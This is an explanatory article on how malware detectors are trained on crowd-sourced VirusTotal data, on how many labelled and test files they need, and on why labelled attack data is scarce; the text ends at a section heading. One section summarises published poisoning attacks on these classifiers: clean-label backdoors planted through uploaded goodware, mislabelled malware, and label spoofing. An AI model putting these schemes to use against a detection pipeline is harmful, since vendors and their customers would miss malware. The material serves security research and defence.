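# Sample size in machine-learning security: scarce attack data and reliance on crowd-sourced and open datasets

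## How a malware detector is trained, and what poisoning means

A malware detector is software that decides whether a file, a message or a piece of network traffic is malicious or harmless. Security companies increasingly build detectors with machine learning instead of writing rules by hand. Engineers collect many examples, mark each one as malicious or harmless, and let a training program work out what separates the two groups. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) put the number of examples at tens to hundreds of millions of files, and they give this as the main reason companies take in files from crowd-sourced platforms. Those platforms accept uploads from anyone, including people who write malware, so an attacker can get chosen files into a company's training data without breaking into the company.

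### One file's route into a detector

Suppose an office worker receives an invoice by email, notices that the attachment is really a Windows program, and uploads it to VirusTotal. VirusTotal is a multi-scanner platform, a service that runs each submitted file through many antivirus engines and publishes their verdicts. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, it uses more than 70 scanners, and users can submit files by hand or by script. An engine that flags the file usually gives it a name, such as "TrojanDownloader:Win32/Nemucod". VirusTotal sends the results to the worker and to the engines' suppliers, which use them to improve their products. It may also share the file itself with paying customers.

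Security vendors are among those customers. They subscribe to a threat feed, a continuing supply of suspicious files. VirusTotal's *File intelligence feed* describes a stream for licence holders only, which delivers a new batch of records each minute, with a record for every file the service analyses. Each record links to its file, and the link works for seven days, according to VirusTotal's *Download a file published in the file feed*. A VirusTotal product brief advertises that licensees can download everything users upload. *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed* covers 328 million reports on 235 million files from a single year, or about 900,000 reports a day.

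The vendor now has the attachment and some 70 verdicts on it, which it must turn into a single label, malicious or benign, for the training program to learn from. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of this step in *EMBER2024*. They built a dataset of 3.2 million files that users first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They fetched the verdicts within a day of the first submission and again at least 90 days later, because antivirus companies keep updating their products, and a file that no engine flagged in January is one that many may flag by April. They labelled a file benign if no engine flagged it in a rescan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if five or more engines without known business ties flagged it. They discarded everything in between. Under these rules, the invoice program would be left out of the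 training set if three engines flagged it and included as malware if forty did.

The benign class consists of goodware, meaning harmless software such as printer drivers, tax programs and game installers. Goodware is hard to cover well because, as Severi and colleagues point out, firms write programs for their own use, popular software has many versions, and different compilers turn the same source code into different files.

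The training program works on features, which are numbers that describe the file, rather than on the file itself. Joyce and colleagues computed 2,568 of them for each Windows program, including its size, how random its bytes look, how many sections it has, and how many certificates its digital signature contains. Their software reads all this from the file without running it, which is called static analysis. Other systems run the file in an isolated virtual machine and record what it does. A detector that uses only these 2,568 numbers can't distinguish two files that share them all, even if one of the files steals passwords.

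Training comes next. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it; theirs ran for 500 rounds. The finished detector takes the features of a new file and returns a score, and the vendor chooses the threshold above which the product blocks the file. Two measures describe how well this works:

- False-positive rate = benign files wrongly flagged ÷ all benign files
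- Recall = malicious files caught ÷ all malicious files

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also raises the false-positive rate, so neither number means much alone. Joyce and colleagues tested their detector on 303,000 benign and 303,000 malicious files from the twelve weeks after the training period. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 94.48%, so the detector flagged about 3,000 harmless programs and missed about 16,700 malicious ones. At that rate, a firm with a million harmless programs on its computers would get 10,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a rate below 0.1%. False alarms are enough of a nuisance that VirusTotal has a separate service for them. According to its *Antivirus Partners*, software developers can upload their own goodware for regular scanning, so that antivirus companies learn which harmless files their engines flag.

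Once the detector passes its tests, the vendor deploys it on customers' machines, where it scores files before they run. Its training data then become less useful as malware authors change their methods and software companies release new programs, a process called concept drift. A detector whose training data end in 2023 has no example of a malware family that first appeared in 2025. Among the industry's own counts, Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% on the year before, and AV-TEST's *Malware* gives more than 450,000 new malicious programs a day. Many of these are probably near-copies of one another, so the figures overstate how much a detector has to learn afresh.

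How quickly drift harms a detector is less clear than those counts suggest. Joyce and colleagues saw little sign of it over their twelve test weeks as a whole. They then tested the detector on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.90 on this test, against more than 0.99 for the whole test set. Part of that gap arises because the second test had one malicious file for every 112 benign ones instead of equal numbers, and this measure falls when malicious files are rare. Still, new versions of known families seem to cause far less trouble than new families do.

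Vendors respond by retraining on recent files, which come from the same feeds. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) describes systems that collect files, extract features and retrain automatically. Each round of retraining gives an attacker another opportunity to get files into the training data.

### Evasion and poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides attacks on this process into those at the training stage, when the model learns from examples, and those at the deployment stage, when it classifies new files.

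Evasion happens after the detector is deployed, when the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and alters the malicious file until it passes. Malware authors have long done this by trial and error, scanning a new build and changing it until no antivirus engine flags it. Dolejš and colleagues did it systematically, by adding material from harmless programs to working malware. They added new sections, and new entries in the list of library functions that a Windows program imports, neither of which changed what the malware did. They had no access to the defender's detector, so they trained a stand-in on public data and tested the altered files on that. Eight additions of each kind changed the verdict from malicious to benign for 50.8% of the malicious files.

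Data poisoning belongs to training. The attacker adds or alters training data in order to change what the model learns, and the altered detector then makes the mistake by itself. A training example that an attacker made or altered for this purpose is a planted sample, and the share of planted samples in the training set is the poisoning rate. (NIST also describes model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's internal parameters directly. That takes access of a different order from an upload form.)

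An attacker who uses evasion has to get a file past an existing detector, and may have to repeat the work for the next piece of malware. Poisoning takes more effort at the start, and the attacker then has to wait while the vendor buys the files, trains the detector and deploys it. In return, according to Severi and colleagues, the attacker may gain a general means of evasion that works for many pieces of malware and against several vendors' detectors.

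### What an attacker may want from poisoning

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the detector worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a bad enough detector is unusable. Its example is a 2008 attack on spam filters. Researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on these messages began to treat ordinary mail as spam. The filter's owner then switches it off, which lets the spam through. An attack of this kind usually shows up in the standard measures, since the false-positive rate rises or recall drops on any decent test set. It can still do harm if the vendor checks these measures only after release.

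A targeted attack changes the detector's verdict on only one file or a handful. Overall accuracy barely changes, because so few files make up a tiny fraction of any test set. The target may be malware that the attacker wants to get through, or it may be a harmless program. *Trust Under Siege*, by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, describes an attacker who makes detectors flag a particular legitimate Android app so that its developer loses reputation and customers.

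With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to choose the file in advance. A backdoor is a learned association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. For a malware detector the trigger is a combination of feature values, say a certain file size together with a certain number of writable sections. Severi and colleagues define the goal by comparing two detectors, *F*, trained on clean data, and *F′*, trained on poisoned data, where 0 means benign and 1 malicious. For an ordinary file *x* the attacker wants

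*F′(x) = F(x)*

and for a malicious file *x\** that contains the trigger,

*F(x\*) = 1* but *F′(x\*) = 0*.

If the first condition holds, a backdoor is hard for a reviewer to detect, because the poisoned detector scores the same as the clean one on every test file without the trigger, and the reviewer doesn't know what the trigger is. A backdoor is also harder for the attacker to carry out than the other attacks, since the attacker has to put the pattern in the planted samples and, later, in the malware. NIST notes that in the research literature only backdoor attacks need control over both training and test data.

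### Correct labels and wrong labels

In the pipeline above, the attacker supplies the file but someone else labels it, so whether a planted sample has the correct label matters a great deal.

In wrong-label poisoning, the planted samples carry false labels, typically malware marked as benign. The detector learns these false labels as if they were true. Lan and colleagues distinguish "label-flip" attacks, which change only the label, from "dirty-label" attacks, which change the features as well. Dolejš and colleagues added their altered malware to the defender's training data with the label "benign". With lightly altered files at a poisoning rate of 2.85%, recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. When the same kind of files were added with correct labels, performance stayed stable.

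Recall dropped because the poisoned detector flagged fewer files, though it ranked them about as well as before. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stayed at 0.992, while the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 and the false-positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The threshold probably rose because the defender set it to keep false positives low, and flagged malware that carries a benign label counts as a false positive in that calculation. Customers would miss the malware whatever the cause, but a defender who noticed could undo much of the damage by resetting the threshold on trusted files. The study is also small, with 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

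Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report a much larger effect from fewer files. When they added mislabelled malware amounting to 0.5% of the training data and retrained the detector, the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The two results don't conflict, because the evasion rate was measured on malware altered to evade detection, whereas Dolejš and colleagues measured recall on a general set of malware, most of which had nothing in common with the planted samples.

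Clean-label poisoning uses planted samples whose labels are correct. The attacker plants goodware, because correctly labelled evasive malware would teach the detector to recognise evasive malware. NIST lists training on such malware among the defences against evasion. In the scheme of Severi and colleagues, the attacker writes the trigger into harmless programs and uploads them. The engines detect nothing, and the vendor correctly labels the files benign. The trigger then appears in many benign files in the training set, so the detector learns to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker then writes the same trigger into malware. A reviewer who rechecked every label would find no errors. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more planted samples than attacks with false labels.

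Label spoofing lets an attacker get harmless apps labelled as malicious without tampering with the labelling system. Lan and colleagues hid a small, well-known piece of malicious code inside harmless Android apps, in a folder that common feature extractors ignore. The code did nothing when the app ran, but antivirus engines recognised it and flagged the apps. A training set that includes such an app pairs the features of a harmless program with the label "malicious". This weakens the assumption of Severi and colleagues, who concentrated on clean-label attacks because they thought an attacker could not control the verdicts of several independent engines.

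### A training set of 600,000 files

Poisoning rates are easier to judge as numbers of files. Severi and colleagues ran their Windows experiments on the original EMBER dataset, the predecessor of EMBER2024. The original has 600,000 labelled training files, half malicious and half benign. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, an attacker has planted 1,500 of them; at 1%, 6,000; and at 4%, 24,000. If all the planted samples are goodware, as in a clean-label backdoor, the attacker's share of the benign class is twice the overall poisoning rate. At a 1% rate, that share is 6,000 of 300,000 files, or 2%.

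Their LightGBM detector, trained on the clean version of this set, had a false-positive rate of 1.12% and missed 1.67% of malware. On the test set of 100,000 benign and 100,000 malicious files, that is 1,120 false alarms and 1,670 misses. These figures are flattering because at least 40 engines had flagged every malicious file in the dataset, so most of the industry already recognised this malware.

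The poisoning rate counts files in the training set, and an attacker may have to upload many more files than end up there. If a vendor drew its 600,000 training files at random from a year's feed of 235 million, an attacker would need to upload more than two million files to expect 6,000 of them, or 1%, in the training set. But vendors have reasons not to draw at random. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates and filled a weekly quota for each file type. For Linux programs, the quota was 250 benign and 250 malicious files because so few were available. That gave them 26,000 Linux files over 52 training weeks, so 260 poisoned files would be 1% of the Linux set.

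## How many examples a detector needs

Engineers need labelled files to train a detector and to test how often the finished detector is wrong. They can calculate how many test files they need with elementary statistics. No formula gives the number of training files in advance, so they have to measure how their own detector improves as they add data.

### Test files and the rule of three

Suppose a vendor runs its detector on *m* benign files and gets no false alarm. The true false-positive rate *p* may still be above zero, because a detector that errs rarely can get through *m* files by luck. If the files are independent of one another, the chance of that is

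*(1 − p)^m*

By convention, the vendor rules out any *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest *p* that survives satisfies

*(1 − p)^m = 0.05*, so *m · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*m*. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial has a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for that case, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

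If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign files, its vendor can support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. To claim a rate below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, the vendor needs about 300,000 benign files, again with no false alarms.

A detector can meet the claimed false-alarm rate and still fail this test. One with a true rate of 1 in 200,000 has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 300,000 files, and even one with a true rate of 1 in a million fails about a quarter of the time. A single false alarm raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*m* to about 4.7/*m*, so the vendor would need about 474,000 files, with no second false alarm, to make the same claim.

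Public test sets are small by this standard. Raising no false alarms on the original EMBER's 100,000 benign test files supports a false-positive rate of 1 in 33,000 at best. The same result on the 303,000 benign test files of Joyce and colleagues would just support 1 in 100,000. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) released nearly 20 million Windows files, with 2.8 million benign ones in the test set. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about 28 false alarms there, give or take five, which is enough for a usable estimate. Harang and Rudd recommend 3 to 4 million files for comparing detectors at low false-positive rates, based on their experience at the security company Sophos.

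Setting the threshold takes more benign files. If engineers choose the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 0.001% on the test files and then report recall on those same files, the false-positive rate in use may be quite different. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) write in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that all the earlier malware research they knew of had either done this or not explained its method. They found that the recall figures could be off by 35% or more in relative terms. They recommend setting the threshold on one set of files and measuring both error rates on another, so a vendor that wants to check a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs two large benign sets.

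Measured recall is also unreliable when there are too few benign files, because only a handful of them determine the threshold. In *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance*, a master's project at the Open University, Illes (2022) kept the malicious test files constant and added benign ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall for some detectors fell sharply at first and settled once there were eight benign files for each malicious one. Illes attributes this to the class ratio, but the number of benign files is probably the better explanation, since recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on the ratio. About a dozen false alarms determined the threshold when the classes were equal, compared with about a hundred at eight to one.

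### Why the false-positive rate must be so low

On most computers nearly every file is harmless, so a tiny error rate on harmless files can produce more alarms than all the malware does. If π is the share of files that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

*share of alarms that are correct = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))*

If a detector with 99% recall scans a million files, 100 of which are malicious, it catches 99 of the malicious files. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless files, so only 99 of its 1,099 alarms (9%) are correct. At a rate of 0.001%, it flags about 10 harmless files, and 99 of its 109 alarms (91%) are correct.

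The malicious share matters as much as the error rate. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate of 80 benign files for each malicious one on a network, and under that assumption a rate of 0.1% is already quite good:

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms if 1 file in 10,000 is malicious | Correct alarms if 1 file in 81 is malicious | Benign test files needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
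| 1% | 1% | 55% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 93% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 99% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 91% | 99.9% | 300,000 |

The table holds recall at 99% in every row, which makes the lower rows look better than they should, because reducing the false-positive rate usually reduces recall too. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (Saxe, 2015) reported 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on more than 400,000 files and called that rate extremely low. If 1 file in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 9% of that detector's alarms would be correct. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies that deploy detectors accept a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% and prefer 0.001% or less.

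### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a detector's error falls as the training set grows. In general machine learning the curve often follows a power law,

*error = α · n^β*

where *n* is the number of training examples, α depends on the problem and β is a negative number that sets the steepness. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports such curves in every field it tested. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but left its steepness unchanged. If β is −0.5, engineers need four times the data to halve the error, and if β is −0.25 they need sixteen times.

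The most detailed public learning curves for Windows malware come from the same project by Illes, who trained detectors on 200 to 204,800 EMBER files, half of them malicious. Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, rose by about two percentage points with each doubling until the training set reached 12,000 to 25,000 files. After that, the gains shrank towards zero.

That levelling-off is partly an effect of the scale. A detector built from boosted decision trees reached 90.3% accuracy with 25,600 files in one run and 93.0% with 102,400 in another, so the error rate was more than a quarter lower with four times the data. A power law through these two points has a β of about −0.23, which implies that halving the 7.0% error rate would take about 2 million files. Two runs are far too few to determine the exponent, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is well above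 the 25,000 files at which the accuracy curve seems to flatten.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much malware a detector catches at a low false-positive rate, which is what a vendor most needs to know. With 6,400 training files, one of these detectors was almost 85% accurate on a balanced test, yet it caught less than 40% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the boosted trees gained about six percentage points of recall each time the training set doubled, up to 12,000 files. Random forests, which combine many separately trained decision trees, gained about five points per doubling over the whole range and showed no sign of levelling off. The project used malware from only 50 families, which makes the task easier than a vendor's.

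Other researchers have found that small training sets are enough. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a neural network's accuracy levelled off at about 80% of the training data, or 12,484 files. *RawMal-TF* (2025) reports only a slight loss in performance with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files. To detect malicious internet domains, *MANTIS* (2025) recommends at least 2,000 labelled examples, because its results began to level off at that number in tests of up to 3,000.

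These results are hard to reconcile with the estimate by Severi and colleagues that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harang and Rudd give the same range for the training sets of commercial detectors and add that performance keeps improving with larger datasets. Neither paper includes a learning curve at that scale, so the figures are better evidence of how much data the industry uses than of how much it needs. Both papers have authors from the security company FireEye, so the two figures may not be independent.

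Much of the gap comes from what the small studies measured. A flattening curve shows that more files from the same collection add little. A vendor's detector has to work on software that no collection contains, and Severi and colleagues give the diversity of goodware as the main difficulty. An experiment in *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification* (2017) fits that explanation. As the training set grew from 5% to 10%, 20% and finally all of 121,115 samples, the share of malware the detector missed hardly changed, while its false-positive rate fell sharply. A few thousand examples seem to be enough to recognise common malware, and additional data mostly helps the detector learn what harmless software looks like.

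### Near-duplicates and rare families

Near-copies inflate training and test sets as well as the industry's counts of new malware. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If *n* files come in groups of *k* similar ones, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective sample size is

*n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

Suppose the 300,000 benign test files are 30,000 programs in ten versions each. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 54,500 independent files, and a test with no false positives only bounds the false-positive rate at 1 in 18,000. If the detector treats all ten versions alike, they are equivalent to 30,000 files and the bound is 1 in 10,000. Duplicates in training data also give some programs more weight than others. Oliver writes in *Is Big Data Enough for Machine Learning in Cybersecurity?* that the security company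 Trend Micro removes duplicates from its email training data because duplicates cause both false alarms and misses.

Malware is especially repetitive because criminals reuse code. Analysts group related malware into families, and a few families usually contain most of the files. In BODMAS, a public collection of Windows malware from 2019 and 2020, 57 of the 582 families contain 51,974 of the 57,293 malicious files, according to *Phantomware* (2026). The other 525 families average about ten files each.

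The effective number of families, 1 ÷ Σ*s*², is one measure of how evenly malware is spread across families, where *s* is each family's share of the files. If one family supplies half of the files and 500 others supply 0.1% each, the effective number is about four, although the collection contains 501 families. High overall recall on this collection would mostly reflect how well the detector catches the largest family.

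In *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification*, almost 70% of the missed malware belonged to rare families, those with fewer than 100 training samples. This helps explain why adding data improved recall so little in that experiment, since most of the new samples presumably came from families the detector could already recognize.

Larger collections contain more malware families, but the number of families grows more slowly than the number of files. Mocko, Ševcech and Chudá (2025), in *Clustering Malware at Scale*, counted about 3,000 families in the 2018 version of EMBER, which has 600,000 training files, and about 9,800 in a security company's own training set of 9.6 million files. The company's set had sixteen times as many files but only a little over three times as many families. The comparison is rough because the company used its own labels and its files go back to 2001.

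The total number of malware families is in dispute. Hastings and Mainieri (2017), in *Computer activity learning from system call time series*, estimated that criminals had created only 3,450 in ten years. If that is right, many supposedly new test files belong to families in the training set, and Hastings and Mainieri warn that researchers may in effect be testing detectors on their training data. The count depends on how analysts distinguish a new family from a new version, so a vendor should use one labelling scheme when comparing its data with someone else's.

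### Drift and biased samples

Training files also lose value with age. Suppose a file loses half its training value every six months and a vendor collects the same number each month. Even an unlimited archive is then worth only about nine months' collection, because the oldest files are worth almost nothing. The six-month figure is an assumption, and a vendor would have to measure its own. Some attacks change much faster. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. But vendors shouldn't simply delete old files. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies described malware still circulating years after it first appeared, and that the researchers saw old malware reappear in Android collections.

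A vendor can see the effect of drift only if it tests a detector on newer files than the detector was trained on. If engineers shuffle files from several years and split them at random, the detector trains on some of the same attacks it is tested on. Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for such tests in TESSERACT, a framework for testing Android detectors. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware, which they put at 10%.

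Chow and colleagues showed that a test can follow these rules and still mislead. They trained DREBIN, a well-known Android detector, on one year of apps and tested it on the next, for four successive pairs of years in the same dataset. Averaged over the test months, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80 for the four pairs. These differences are larger than the gain from doubling the data in most learning curves, so an engineer who measures a curve on a single split may mistake an easy year for the benefit of more files. Chow and colleagues recommend moving the split through the dataset and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

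Recent malware is also the hardest to label, so a vendor's newest data are usually only partly labeled. In *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (2026), a detector that kept learning from new data reached about 75% accuracy with labels for 90% of the malware and about 65% with labels for half. The paper describes the second result as still accurate, but 65% seems low for a security product.

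No amount of data makes up for collecting malware and benign software from different places. Arp and colleagues warned in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022) that a detector may then learn where a file came from instead of what it does. Chow and colleagues tested this by training DREBIN on 20,000 Android apps, with malware from one group of app markets and benign apps from another. F1 was 0.90 on new apps when each class came from the same markets as in training, and 0.08 when they swapped the markets. Adding another 20,000 apps collected the same way would raise the test score without teaching the detector anything more about malware.

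Even when both classes come from the same source, results may not carry over to another source. Trained and tested on apps from Google Play, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.78, but on apps from other markets its F1 fell to 0.27. Collecting a few thousand apps from the markets that customers use is likely to help more than collecting many more from Google Play. *MLRan* (2025), which describes a dataset of ransomware behaviour, similarly argues that no size is definitively sufficient and that a small representative dataset is more useful than a large biased one.

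Chow and colleagues did calculate a minimum size for one case, Android apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. They started from the margin of error that pollsters use. Estimating a share to within *e* at 95% confidence takes at most

*n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ e²*

items, or 9,604 for a margin of one percentage point. They adjusted this for the size of the app population and for checking several characteristics at once, such as file size and permissions.

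When they applied the method to all apps together, it gave a sample of about 27,000 apps, of which only 206 were malicious. The five detectors they tested with this sample were nearly useless, with average F1 scores of 0.11 or lower. When they applied the method to each class separately, it gave 19,645 malicious and 26,946 benign apps. They then raised the benign class to 176,805 to reach the realistic ratio of nine benign apps to one malicious, for a total of 196,450 apps.

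Detectors scored lower on the larger dataset, where the best had an average F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.61 for the best on the nearly balanced one, because a realistic number of benign apps leaves more room for false alarms. A dataset of this size resembles the app population in the chosen characteristics, but that does not guarantee a good detector. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out rare families. They also surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found none whose creators had explicitly justified its size.

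### Estimating the shortfall

A vendor can combine these methods to estimate how many files it lacks from each family and month. A single total is of little use because extra files from one family or month don't make up for missing files from another.

1. Work out the test set from the conditions of use. The vendor estimates what share of customers' files is malicious and uses the formula for correct alarms to choose a false-positive rate. Three divided by that rate is the minimum number of independent benign files, and the vendor needs a second set of similar size for the threshold. Detectors that will raise an occasional false alarm need more.

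2. Group the near-duplicates in the existing data and count groups instead of files. The engineers then tabulate the groups by class, month and family. For goodware, which has no families, they can use the publisher or the type of program.

3. Measure a learning curve for each class. The engineers train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the groups, always test on later months, and repeat this with several starting dates. They vary the goodware while keeping the malware constant, and then the reverse, which shows which class is holding the detector back. Suppose that the share of missed malware falls from 8% to 7% when the malware grows from 400,000 to 800,000 groups, and the target is 5%. The implied β is −0.19, so the vendor needs 5.7 times its present data, or a further 3.8 million groups. That reaches well beyond the measured range, and the engineers should repeat the estimate after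 each large addition.

4. Set a minimum for each family that customers are likely to meet. The misses in *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification* suggest 100 training samples as a first guess. By that standard, the 525 small families in BODMAS lack at least 47,000 files between them, nearly as many as the whole collection of malware. Families need test files as well. If a detector catches all 30 test files from a family, the rule of three still allows it to miss up to 10% of that family.

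5. Find out how long the training data stay useful. The engineers test a detector on each month after its training data end and note when recall, at the chosen false-positive rate, falls below what the vendor will accept. That sets how often to retrain. Within the period they train on, they look for months with too few groups in either class. When they thin out an overfull class, they should keep each month's and each family's share, because Ceschin and colleagues warn that random removal can erase some of them. They also need reliable dates. Chow and colleagues found that the date of an app's first submission to VirusTotal was a poor guide to when it appeared on Google Play.

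6. Compare each gap with what exists. The vendor can usually fill a shortage of common goodware by collecting more of it. If only twelve files of a family are known, no supplier can provide the other 88, and the vendor has to use training methods that work with few examples.

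## Why labelled attack data is scarce, and where vendors get it

Security vendors can be short of training data even though they have far more files than they can use. Antivirus firms had counted over a billion different malicious programs by 2014, according to *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018). But many of a vendor's files are near-copies of malware it already has, and the rest take time to label. Companies with good labels often can't or won't share them.

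### What a day's files contain

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues examined all 1,261,882 new files that one large security company took from its feeds on 18 November 2015. The files came from up to 17 sources, including VirusTotal, partner companies, customers and computer emergency response teams. About a fifth were pieces of firmware, the software that starts a computer, probably because VirusTotal had just launched a service for analysing it. Only 172,612 were ordinary Windows programs, the kind the researchers wanted to study. Two malware families, Allaple and Virut, made up 41% of those, although both were more than ten years old. Allaple makes several different copies of itself on each machine it infects, and every copy counts as a new file.

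The researchers automatically sorted 85% of the programs, using engine verdicts and records of what each program did in a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine). That left 26,192 for people to examine. Analysts checked random samples of these, and the researchers estimated that about two-thirds were harmless and 5,400 to 7,600 were working malware. So a day's intake of more than a million files contained a few thousand malicious programs that automatic tools couldn't sort. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the researchers picked a busy day and the mix has surely changed since 2015.

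### How long an analyst needs

Malware researchers often say that an analyst needs ten hours to analyze one unfamiliar file. The figure appears in *Unveiling Zeus* (2013), and *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019) gives it for analysts at the internet company Verisign, whose customers pay for detailed reports on how malware works. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) and *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) both cite it to explain why researchers don't label large collections by hand. The figure looks more like one group's working experience than the result of a timed study. The ten hours also cover a full account of what the file does, whereas a detector needs only a verdict of malicious or benign.

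Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues timed six analysts, with two to six years' experience, as they gave verdicts on files. The analysts received the engine verdicts and a sandbox report for each file, and spent between 30 seconds and 90 minutes on it. At their average pace of two and a quarter minutes per file, a quick look at 24,000 files would take 900 hours. The researchers assumed that files that left the analysts unsure would need at least an hour each.

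Vendors receive too many files for analysts to label them all by hand, even at about two minutes each. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, put a typical antivirus company's intake at over 350,000 suspicious programs a day. Labelling those at two and a quarter minutes each would take about 1,640 full-time analysts. In the example of estimating a shortfall, the vendor that needed another 3.8 million groups of malware would have to pay for about 80 years of one analyst's work, even with only one label per group.

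The six analysts also relied heavily on the engines for their quick verdicts, and in some cases called a file malicious just because more than half of the engines had flagged it. A vendor that buys labels like these to check the engines is partly checking them against their own results.

It can take longer to establish that a file is harmless than that it is malicious. Aonzo and colleagues had 110 people, 38 of them experts, classify 20 programs in an online game where each piece of information used up points. Experts looked at many more features when the program was harmless, since they had to rule out every sign of bad intent. In the 2015 files, about a third of the apparently harmless programs that did nothing in the sandbox still needed closer analysis, mostly because they had no digital signature and could have contained hidden malicious code. VirusTotal's internal list of known goodware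 matched only 25 of the 172,612 programs, so it could save little of this work.

Language models may already be reducing these times. An analyst at the security company G DATA (2026) had spent about six hours working out how a difficult sample encrypted its files and writing a script to decrypt them. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in 30 minutes, and the analyst allowed another hour to check it and make it work on similar samples. This is one case from a vendor's blog, and the task was harder than giving a verdict. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) warns that nobody can measure such savings precisely, because the time depends on the analyst's skill and whether they have seen something similar. Its own estimates could be wrong by a day. Botacin's *What do malware analysts want from academia?* (2024) surveyed 21 professional analysts in early 2023. None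 had fully automated their work, and ten did most of it by hand.

Full expert analysis is still rare, so researchers collect it second-hand. For *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) looked for malware whose family an expert had established, in thousands of public reports that 14 security organisations published over five years. Only 644 reports contained a detailed analysis and clearly labelled files. These reports identified 4,369 files but did not include them, and the researchers could obtain only 3,095 that were Windows programs. That was still the largest public collection of its kind. The researchers knew of no reference dataset whose creators had analysed every file themselves.

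### Copyright, privacy and secrecy

Goodware is hard to share because most of it is copyrighted, so publishing a large collection would mean giving away other companies' software. In the EMBER2024 paper, Joyce and colleagues say that EMBER's creators still cannot legally provide its benign files and instead publish each file's features and its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

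Features are enough to train a standard detector, but a researcher who has only the features can't run the program, compute different features or inspect the program to check its label. *RawMal-TF* provides the original malware files for these reasons. EMBER2024 comes with code that downloads the originals from VirusTotal, but only people with suitable access can use it. Some files may also disappear, since VirusTotal can remove confidential or copyrighted material uploaded by mistake.

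A customer's suspicious document may contain a contract or a medical record, and some customers allow a security product to send back only the file's hash. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues left customer data out of their study because the company never shared it with outsiders. Even among the files from the company's feeds, 10% were not on VirusTotal, and the researchers did not have permission to upload them. Four of the 21 analysts in Botacin's survey said they were not allowed to use public sandboxes, which by default share the files they receive.

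Labelled data is also valuable to competitors. According to *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, the largest collections in research on malware families, with 100,000 to a million files, belong to companies that could afford to build them and don't want to lose the advantage. The company that lent Mocko and colleagues its 9.6 million training files did not let them disclose details of the data. Large companies do exchange files by agreement. But Joyce and colleagues point out that an independent researcher may not be able to afford a commercial feed. A small vendor also has fewer customers to collect from and less to offer in exchange.

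### New attacks leave few examples

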